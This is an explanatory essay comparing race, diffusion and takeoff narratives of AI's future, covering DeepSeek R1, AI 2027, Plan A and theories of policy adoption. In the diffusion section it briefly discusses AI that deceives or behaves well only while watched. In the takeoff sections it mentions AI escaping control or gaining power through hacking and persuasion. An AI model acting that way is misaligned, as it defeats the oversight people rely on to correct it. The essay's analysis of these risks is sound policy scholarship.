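# Grand narratives of AI's future and how governments come to adopt one

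## What is a grand narrative of AI?

A grand narrative of AI is a broad story about where artificial intelligence is heading. It combines a claim about causes, a forecast and a recommendation. Three such narratives shape what governments do about AI. In the race narrative, states, above all the United States and China, compete for a lead in AI that will decide who holds power. In the diffusion narrative, AI changes society gradually, at the speed at which people and institutions adopt it. In the takeoff narrative, AI will soon automate AI research and then improve very fast, to a level far above human ability. People often believe parts of two of these narratives at once.

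*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known version of the diffusion narrative and gives the clearest account of how a grand narrative fits together. It presents its thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. "Normal" here refers to technologies like electricity and the internet, so it does not mean minor.

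In one grand narrative of AI, the causal claim is that a new capability reaches society slowly, in several steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations rearrange themselves around them. Each step limits how fast the capability can spread. Electrification is the model case. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, the gains barely showed in the productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign whole factories around production lines. The forecast is therefore that AI's large economic effects will take decades even if the models improve quickly. The resulting recommendation is to work on how people deploy AI and on making institutions resilient, and to avoid drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never come.

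A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), calls the causal framework the core of the thesis and the specific impacts secondary. It also describes the thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction", arguing that human choices could still produce very different futures. This makes a grand narrative hard to test. Someone who expects gradual change and also wants it will back policies that keep change gradual, so the forecast may come true partly because of those policies.

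The other two narratives have the same structure. Believers in a race think a lead in AI turns into economic and military power, expect one side to end up well ahead, and want to make sure it is theirs. Believers in a takeoff think AI that does AI research will speed that research up, expect superintelligence within years, and want ways to control it in place before then. A grand narrative needs all three parts, so a trend line without a causal claim doesn't count, and neither does advice without a forecast.

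### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work as well as people can. Definitions vary somewhat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some people use the word for AI that outthinks all of humanity combined.

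Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The number and skill of human researchers now limit how fast the field moves. If AI did most of the research, that limit would no longer apply, and each better system would be better at building the next. Rendall and colleagues add that the loop could include chip design and manufacturing as well as software. People who expect this process to be fast call it an intelligence explosion.

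A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever holds it could dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that self-improvement could produce one. Once AI does AI research, the argument goes, progress compounds, so even a small gap between the leader and everyone else keeps growing. The leader can then use its AI to develop weapons and defences until it can easily neutralise any opponent, including nuclear powers. This argument brings a claim about takeoff into the race narrative, which is why people who accept both can think a lead of a few months matters enormously.

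Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of this vocabulary. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They also object to defining AGI as AI that can do all economically valuable tasks, because the set of valuable tasks keeps changing. Once a machine does a task, the task tends to lose value and people move on to other work. They doubt that anyone could say for certain, even afterwards, that AGI had been built.

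### Forecasts, scenarios and paradigms

A dated forecast names an outcome and a deadline, so that anyone can score it later. Because the outcome must be clear enough that nobody can dispute whether it happened, forecasters narrow the question. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defines "human-machine intelligence parity" through exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%. The two think this definition is so watered down that the forecast reveals little about how AI will affect anybody's job. Their criticism is fair, because a question narrowed this way may no longer be the one a minister needs answered. A grand narrative keeps the broader question but can't be scored as clearly.

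Narratives contain forecasts that people can check. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. But the result of one forecast seldom settles the larger story, because the people who hold it also decide what the result means. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as normal technology surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they told their new sympathisers that the release was the wrong reason to be persuaded. They had claimed that AI's impact would be slow however fast its capabilities grew, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about it. This is consistent, but it is less clear what would change their own minds. They do concede that they are more likely to be wrong if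 somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

A scenario describes one possible path in detail, often year by year, and its writer need not think that path the most likely. The best-known one in AI is *AI 2027*, a takeoff story published two weeks before the normal-technology essay. Its writers have pressed Narayanan and Kapoor for a scenario of their own. The two replied that 2027 would look pretty much like 2025, and that forecasting by scenario only makes sense to people who already hold the superintelligence view. The second claim seems too strong, since a detailed scenario can also describe slow change. An earlier scenario does give their caution some support. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor judge its technical predictions "eerily accurate" and its social ones wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

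A paradigm is a framework of assumptions that determines which questions people ask and what they count as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor list the parts of a worldview, which reinforce one another: assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, tools for finding things out, predictions and possibly values. Most of that list describes a paradigm, and a grand narrative adds a forecast and advice. People with different paradigms can draw different conclusions from the same survey. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, and many commentators took this as proof of record-breaking uptake. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that most of those people used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both sides accepted the survey but disagreed about which of its numbers measures adoption.

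### One event, three readings

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called R1. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, noted that it was the first model to publicly match the performance of OpenAI's o1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and charged $2.19 per million tokens (short chunks of text) of output, compared with $60 for o1, according to *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week* (2025). Investors responded by selling American stocks. Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*, reported a $1 trillion sell-off, including $600 billion in the chipmaker Nvidia, which was the largest one-day loss on record for a single company.

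To people who believed in a race, DeepSeek's R1 meant that China was catching up. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" and told American industry to focus on winning. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepSeek, made a longer argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China had them too, it might devote its AI to military uses and take the lead in everything. If it did not, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI would help to build better AI. He therefore supported tighter export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad. Senator Josh Hawley went much further and introduced a bill to ban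 trade with China in AI technology and joint research with Chinese entities. The Internet Governance Project (2025), in *DeepSeek, do you believe it is a national security threat?*, complained that the bill was not based on any risk analysis.

Even people who agreed on the goal of American leadership disagreed about the means. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to do more with less computing power. Amodei answered that DeepSeek had not been very short of chips. It reportedly owned 50,000 from a recent Nvidia generation, within a factor of two or three of what the big American laboratories had.

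On the diffusion reading, R1 was good news. Trump gave a version of this reading in the same remarks, calling cheaper AI "a positive". The economist Amar Bhidé (2025) asked whether Americans should treat DeepSeek's models, if they proved genuine, as a mortal threat or as a gift to the world. He compared them to the advance over Edison's expensive direct current that kept electric light from remaining a luxury for the rich. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. On this reading, a government should help people use cheap models. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend AI literacy, workforce training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid. They expect attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands to achieve little, because the knowledge needed to build it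 has already spread too widely.

To people who expected a takeoff, R1 meant less time. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, saw it as the latest in a line of models going back to 2018. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage (2025) concluded that AI that rivals and then exceeds human intelligence is easier and cheaper to build than almost anyone realizes, and that the United States will have no monopoly on it. He wanted export controls too, but he also wanted Washington to work with Beijing on measuring dangerous capabilities and to share lessons on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Yoshua Bengio, who led the first International AI Safety Report, said that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", and called for heavier regulation, according to *International report warns against loss of control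 over AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2025).

A company two years ahead of its rivals can pause for six months to test a system it fears is dangerous, but a company eight months ahead probably can't. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's underlying model came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Someone who believes in a race wants to widen that gap. Someone who expects a takeoff sees it as roughly all the time the leader has for safety, and someone who thinks institutions need decades to absorb AI has little reason to care about it. *DeepSeek: Don't Panic* (2025) reports that the podcaster Nathan Labenz counted the word "control" 24 times in Amodei's essay. Every instance referred to export controls and none to controlling AI.

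R1 did little to show which reading was right. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI had been falling about fourfold a year, which put DeepSeek's model on the existing trend or a little behind it. The new development was that a Chinese company had got there first. Brundage also saw R1 as a continuation of existing trends. Holders of all three narratives could have expected a cheap, strong model from a company just behind the leaders sooner or later, and most people seem to have held the same narrative after R1 as before.

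### Why governments lean on such stories, and what adopting one means

Policymakers have to act on a technology that is new, changes quickly and puzzles even experts. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine (2026) argues that people who share no expertise rely on familiar stories. The term "AI" adds to the difficulty because it covers both spam filters and systems whose makers hope to match the human mind, so two officials in the same meeting may be picturing different machines. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) traces grand claims of an imminent AI revolution through the field's seventy-year history. He treats this history as a reason for suspicion, though failed predictions about the programs of the 1960s are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

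Governments also have to commit before the evidence is in, even when officials have no story about the coming decade. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, a $280 billion package with $52 billion in subsidies for domestic chipmaking, and a decision on that scale depends on some view of what chips will be worth in ten years. Regulation also commits governments early, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that rules tend to fix categories in place. A law that labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" classifies those fields before anyone knows which tasks AI will do there, and some of those tasks may be as harmless as reading scanned text.

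A government has adopted a narrative when the narrative determines its policy goals, budgets, appointments and permitted options, not only its speeches. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) use a related idea, the sociotechnical imaginary, which is a shared vision of the future that comes to shape institutions' agendas, funding and rules. They compared three manifestos, one warning of extinction, one urging acceleration and one concerned with present harms, and found that such narratives tend to treat AI's course as fixed, which narrows the range of policies that look reasonable. A close reading of three texts can show what a story rules out for its believers, but not whether any government adopted it.

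To tell whether a government has adopted a narrative, one has to look at what it does. Trump's remarks on DeepSeek drew on two narratives and committed his administration to neither. Hawley's bill was only a proposal, as was the 2024 call by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite that call as a sign that the race narrative has taken hold. The CHIPS Act is much better evidence because it committed money. Boine traces it to a 2021 report by a national commission on AI, which warned about American dependence on Taiwanese chips and was full of Cold War parallels. It is harder to say whether the narrative led Congress to spend the money or gave it a good reason to spend what it already wanted to spend. A narrative can also change which policies officials consider acceptable,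 which is harder to observe than a budget but may matter more. In Boine's account, once American officials saw AI as a new Cold War, export controls felt natural to them and cooperation with China on safety began to look naive.

Like the AI narratives, the rival accounts of world politics that Fukuyama, Mearsheimer, Huntington and Kaplan offered around the end of the Cold War each combine a cause, a forecast and advice for governments. Their forecasts can now be checked against more than thirty years of events.

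## What do the race, diffusion and takeoff narratives claim?

The diffusion and takeoff narratives make opposite claims about how fast AI will change the world. The race narrative is about who is competing and for what, so someone who believes it still needs a view about speed. Much of what they want governments to do follows from that view.

### The race narrative

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligent AI, made the best-known case for the race in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis. His argument, most of it in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, runs roughly like this:

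1. Superintelligence gives whoever has it decisive economic and military power.
2. A lead in AI lasts, because the leader's AI helps to extend it.
3. China is trying to get there first, or soon will be.
4. So the United States and its allies must get there first, with as long a lead as they can manage.

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that better technology can be decisive. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. A US-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth. He supposes that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. On that assumption, a lead of one to three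 years in superintelligence would give as great a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

Aschenbrenner thinks it would defeat nuclear deterrence as well, since better sensors could find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the launchers. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is no evidence about disarming a country that has them. A state that saw that it was losing its deterrent would also have good reason to act early. Aschenbrenner accepts that unknown frictions could slow things down, but replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike inventions and that a billion superintelligent scientists could do a lot.

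The takeoff narrative claims that AI research will speed itself up. Unless it does, a lead won't last, because rivals will catch up by copying. Aschenbrenner himself thinks security at American laboratories is so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even a finished model. He expects the American lead in algorithms to be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, so he wants the laboratories to tighten security very soon. That would help against spies but not against rivals who work out the same methods themselves.

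He makes a good case that China is able to race for AGI, but a weaker one that it intends to. Chinese factories can make chips with 7-nanometre features, the generation Nvidia used for its A100. He estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B is only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip on performance per dollar. He expects the largest clusters to run short of electricity before they run short of chips, and in a decade China built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. But he writes about "if and when" China's leaders wake up to AGI, so his premise that China would race was a forecast, and people still dispute whether it is racing.

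Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly because the leader can use some of it to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, objects that racing causes the danger. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he lists five huge problems that a race to superintelligence creates, including mass job loss, a third world war and AIs that nobody can control. Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative, a treaty, is fanciful because any government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see what it could gain by breaking the deal first. He may be right about treaties, but his own plan has a similar weakness. It works only if the leader pauses to use the lead for safety, and a leader who believes in the race would see that pause as giving time to the enemy.

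If the race narrative is right, we should see a large Chinese state effort, determined attempts to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and training clusters that cost $100 billion and then $1 trillion. The gap between leaders and followers should also widen once AI does much of the research. Aschenbrenner recommends tight security, fast building of power plants and data centres, and an alliance of democracies that first wins and then sets rules for everyone else. He compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, which the United States backed with military power. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a similar "entente" of democracies that would secure its chip supply, deny chips to its adversaries, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined.

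David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, also talked about winning a race, but he defined winning by market share: America wins if the world runs on American chips and models. This kind of victory has no specific date and doesn't require superintelligence. The two definitions of winning can lead to opposite policies. When Nvidia sells advanced chips to a foreign buyer outside the alliance, Amodei sees the United States giving away part of its lead, while someone who thinks like Sacks sees another customer who won't be buying from Huawei. Both would say they want America to win the AI race, so you can infer very little about someone's position on export controls from that phrase alone.

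### The diffusion narrative

The diffusion narrative joins the work of Narayanan and Kapoor to that of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Its premises are:

1. AI changes society when people use it, and not when researchers invent it.
2. Each stage between invention and widespread use has its own speed limit, and better models remove few of them.
3. People and organisations can keep control of AI as it spreads.
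4. So countries gain power by spreading AI through their economies, whoever invents it first.

The speed limits do most of the work. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and the things that hold it back:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
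| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the tool helps people | Models can do a task but not reliably |
| Early use | Individuals building simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Self-driving cars show how slow the step from method to product can be. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing itself, because losing a game does no harm. Cars learn in a similar loop, in which better driving lets them collect better data. But each round had to be safe before the next could be larger, so development took more than two decades.

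A tool for predicting sepsis shows why safety slows early use. Epic, a hospital software company, built the tool, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, that is, whether someone had already spotted the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still ran on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

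*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* responds to the objection that software reaches everybody at once by distinguishing deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which is people adopting it. ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million users within about two months, but it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

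A better objection is that AI might do the adapting itself. Factories had to rebuild their floors around the electric motor, but an AI that works like a competent colleague might fit into a firm as it is, the way a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so it isn't written down for an AI to learn, and that the tasks AI speeds up are seldom the bottlenecks. Their reply is convincing for hospitals and courts, but less so for software, where computers can check much of the work and there is little regulation. Coding agents spread quickly in early 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor's theory gives little reason to expect such speed in any field.

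They argue that AI can be controlled without solving alignment. They want audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and systems that get only the access they need. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it did it. They think organisations naturally filter out dangerous systems, because nobody hands important decisions to an AI that has failed at minor ones. If you send a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tries to steal them, you shut it down and redesign it.

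This works only if behaviour in small matters predicts behaviour in large ones. The standard worry about misaligned AI is that a capable system could behave well only while it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and note that defenders can look inside the system. They also classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the matter. The comparison is a little too comforting, because astronomers could watch YR4 without changing its path, while AI companies change the systems they study every few months. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI will spread slowly through safety-critical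 fields but rejects the label "normal", because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

The premise about national power comes from Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that have uses throughout the economy. Ding thinks countries rose in past industrial revolutions by spreading these technologies widely, rather than by dominating the newest industries first and collecting the profits, as the usual theory holds. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries and became the leading economy. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding applied this to AI, arguing that political leaders fixate on the wrong things and that the United States is better than China at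 spreading key technologies. He expects the contest to last decades and thinks a small manufacturer in Iowa matters as much to it as a laboratory in San Francisco.

Ding's cases are about economies, and their implications for armies are less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor note that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power, because a country that runs unsafe reactors mostly harms itself. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power and leave military AI out of their analysis. They therefore disagree with Aschenbrenner less directly than it seems, since his case for racing is mostly about weapons.

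People who hold the diffusion narrative expect benchmark scores to jump while hours of use and productivity climb slowly. They also expect unsafe competition to break out in particular industries, where regulators can usually end it. Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo had a strong safety record and led the field, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

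They recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks whose source nobody can predict. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because it creates single points of failure. Worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows, and a world that relied on two or three AI models would be similarly exposed. Some of their proposals, such as early warning systems, should appeal to every camp. Others, including the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They admit this but still cautiously recommend those policies, and say that governments should be ready to change course.

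### The takeoff narrative

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the takeoff story through a fictional company called OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its competitors, which uses its AI to speed up its own research. They wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down. The title caused some confusion, as 2027 was the year they thought most likely for AGI and not their median, which was somewhat later. Stripped of its plot, the argument is:

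1. AI will soon do all the coding at an AI company.
2. It will then match the best human researchers at deciding what to try.
3. After that AI improves itself, and may reach superintelligence within months or a few years.
4. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so governments have to act before it exists.

The timescales get so short because they shrink in proportion to the speed-up in research, *m*. At *m* = 2, the field moves twice as fast as it would with human researchers alone. A year of progress at the old pace takes 12/*m* months, which is eight months at *m* = 1.5, three months at *m* = 4 and about two weeks at *m* = 25. At *m* = 25, a government that needs a year to pass a law would be regulating technology that was 25 years out of date at the old pace of progress.

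But *m* describes the whole research process, and it is much harder to raise than the speed of any one part. If a quarter of research time were spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, *m* could not go above 4, even if AI did everything else instantly.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since built a mathematical model of the story. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. In the first, AI improves at coding until it could replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecast starts from tests by the evaluation group METR, which measure how long the hardest tasks AI can complete would take a skilled person. The modellers extend the trend in these results, adjusting it downwards because chips, money and recruits may run short, and upwards because AI already helps with the research. They also have to guess how long a task must be before success at it means that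 coding is fully automated. That guess is very uncertain, and Kokotajlo wondered whether a month was enough or whether it should be a hundred years.

The next stage automates what the modellers call research taste, the judgement used to choose a direction, pick experiments worth running and learn from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which faster coding has already made quicker to start. When AI matches the best human researcher's taste, the company no longer needs human researchers.

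Rapid self-improvement comes next. It could speed up as AI gets better at research, or fizzle out as good ideas get harder to find. If the first doubling of *m* takes *T* months and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take *T*(1 − *bⁿ*)/(1 − *b*) months. The forecast behind *AI 2027* put *b* at about 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take less than 17 months, and no number of doublings would take more than 20. If *b* were 1.2, the same five doublings would take nearly four years.

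In the newer model, the middle estimate is 1.2, counting only improvements in taste. The argument depends heavily on this number, which nobody can measure yet. Doublings get faster in just 38% of the simulations. More chips and faster coding would also speed up progress, so a quick takeoff remains possible even if improvements in taste alone don't make doublings faster. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years.

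The newer model also put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, partly because the group had found a mistake in its earlier work, which assumed that research never gets harder. Kokotajlo still expected at the time that his next revision would move the dates somewhat earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about self-improvement, which surprised Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* writers. They explained in their guide that the limits on powerful AI are mostly outside the AI. However often a system redesigns itself, it still needs data from hospitals, permission from regulators and customers who trust it. They also thought in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. That view is harder to defend now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

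Takeoff proponents can reasonably reply that the most important outside limit on AI research is computing power for experiments, which the model includes. The other limits barely apply, because an AI company that uses its own AI for research is its own customer and needs no regulator's approval. Lifland adds that companies could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

This answers the objection as far as research goes, but it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence in a data centre would have any power over the outside world. People who expect a takeoff think it would, through hacking, persuasion or a government eager to use it against a rival. Narayanan and Kapoor think that power comes from access and that people decide who gets access. I don't expect any benchmark result to resolve this disagreement, because it is about institutions.

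Kokotajlo listed observations that would change his views. AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing about fourfold a year. He would expect AGI sooner if it grew at least fourfold again in 2026, and later if it only doubled. He expected little evidence within the year about how fast takeoff would be. This is a problem for policy, because the clearest evidence of a fast takeoff would come only once it was under way.

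### Plan A

In July 2026 the same group published a recommendation. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and describes it as what should happen, not what will. Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It assumes that neither country trusts the other:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
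2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres the size of small cities. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed sites that both sides can inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it for both countries at the same time.

In the mid-2030s, they cap AI systems at roughly the level of top human geniuses. Huge numbers of these systems spend years working on alignment inside data centres they can't escape. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them control over things like nuclear launches, while humans still make ordinary policy.

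Plan A's slowdown is slow compared with a takeoff, but the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group also doesn't want to wait much longer than 2040, because arms control deals tend to collapse, better algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on modest hardware, and a government might be hiding the missing 1.5% of chips. The group calculates that a secret project on those chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

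That calculation is a reply to Aschenbrenner, who rejects treaties because one side could break out too easily. He and Kokotajlo agree that superintelligence is near and would be decisive. They disagree about whether inspectors could catch a cheat in time, a question engineers can at least work on. One critic in the *AI 2040* comment thread thinks the danger is instead that researchers who are free to share ideas might discover an algorithm so efficient that counting chips no longer helps. Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that banning researchers from talking to each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

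The politics look harder than the inspections. Axios' *First look* described a gridlocked Congress and an administration that had only just come around to AI safety. Kokotajlo answered that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than Plan A. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances until they can go ahead safely. The coalition would cap the computation used in any training run and restrict dangerous research, but leave today's AI in use.

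### How the narratives combine

Aschenbrenner believes in both the race and the takeoff. Ding thinks great powers compete over AI, but over decades. Kokotajlo believes in the takeoff and wants to call off the race, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both. All four positions are coherent, so a politician who talks about the AI race could expect either a few years of emergency or a few decades of industrial policy.

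*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, separates two questions. The first is whether AI research automates itself and capabilities grow fast, or progress is gradual. The second is whether one dominant actor ends up controlling advanced AI or several compete. The narratives fit on the resulting grid roughly as follows.

| | One dominant actor | Several competing actors |
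|---|---|---|
| Fast | Aschenbrenner's hope: a democratic alliance with a lead of years | Aschenbrenner's fear: two rivals neck and neck |
| Gradual | What Narayanan and Kapoor fear: a few companies own the AI that everyone depends on | What Narayanan and Kapoor want: many suppliers and widely available models |

Plan A belongs in the top right box, as an attempt to make that outcome survivable. Plateau, the Centre's own scenario for the bottom right, shows how much the race narrative depends on fast AI progress. When progress stalls, defence analysts stop believing that AI will give anyone a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades. In one version of the ending, a last enormous training run succeeds after all, and a competitor matches it within four months.

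Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027* tends to produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. This seems true of some combinations, such as thinking both that superintelligence will soon be decisive and that AI only ever gains power through slow adoption. But someone can consistently think that AI research will automate itself within a few years and that hospitals will take twenty years to catch up.

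The narratives conflict most sharply over particular decisions, such as whether an American company should publish the weights of a powerful model so that anyone can run it. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly welcome this, because it spreads the benefits and avoids dependence on a few suppliers. Someone who thinks like Sacks might welcome it too, provided that the world adopts the American model rather than a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner would object that it gives the model to China, and Kokotajlo's group wants companies to be open about everything except the weights. There is no obvious compromise, because a company can't publish only part of a model's weights in any useful way or take them back later.

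Some serious worries don't fit any of the three narratives well. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues used the term gradual disempowerment for the possibility that people lose control without any takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and if AI fills those roles, institutions could slowly stop serving anyone. The change would be as gradual as in the diffusion narrative, but the outcome would be as bad as a takeoff that goes wrong. Other critics think that talk about the future distracts from harm AI is doing now. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view when they argue that, if AI is a normal technology, bias, surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophe. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers about AGI for treating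 it as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Their criticism applies best to the optimists, because Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner also expect AI to sweep existing institutions aside but fear this.

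## How does a government come to adopt a narrative?

Few people who tell the race, diffusion and takeoff stories hold office, so someone in government has to adopt a story before it can shape policy. Political scientists have studied how this happened with economic doctrines, arms control and wars. They disagree on some important points, including whether a failed policy weakens or strengthens the story behind it.

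### Policy windows

John Kingdon set out one influential account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes it as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

Kingdon divides policymaking into three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials start to see a condition as a problem because a statistic changes, a disaster happens or an existing programme disappoints them. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that even a newly appointed judge can shift it. When the three streams come together,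 they open what Kingdon calls a policy window, in which someone with a finished proposal can present it as the answer to a current problem. Most windows close before anyone uses them, because attention shifts to other issues.

*Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) gives an example from Britain in the 1970s. Before Labour came to office, Treasury officials had designed a new way to cap departments' spending. They offered it to the chancellor once spending was out of control.

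A narrative is more likely to be adopted if its supporters have a proposal that a ministry could start on immediately. The race narrative has several, such as export controls and factory subsidies. Plan A, the proposal for joint American and Chinese control of new AI chips, needs systems that don't exist and a rival's consent. Supporters of the diffusion narrative have easy proposals, like workforce training, but gradual change produces few shocks that would prompt a government to act on them.

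Kingdon's account explains when a government takes up an idea better than it explains why officials see one kind of problem rather than another. Officials could see a cheap Chinese AI model as a security problem, a trade problem or no problem.

### Experts in government

Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued that officials often learn what kind of problem they have from an epistemic community. This is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Their influence grows in steps:

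1. Officials face an issue so technical that they don't know what their own country's interest in it is.
2. They turn to specialists, often after a crisis has upset their usual habits.
3. The specialists explain the causes and likely consequences, and officials work out their interests from that explanation.
4. Specialists take posts in ministries and international bodies, so their view can outlast the crisis.

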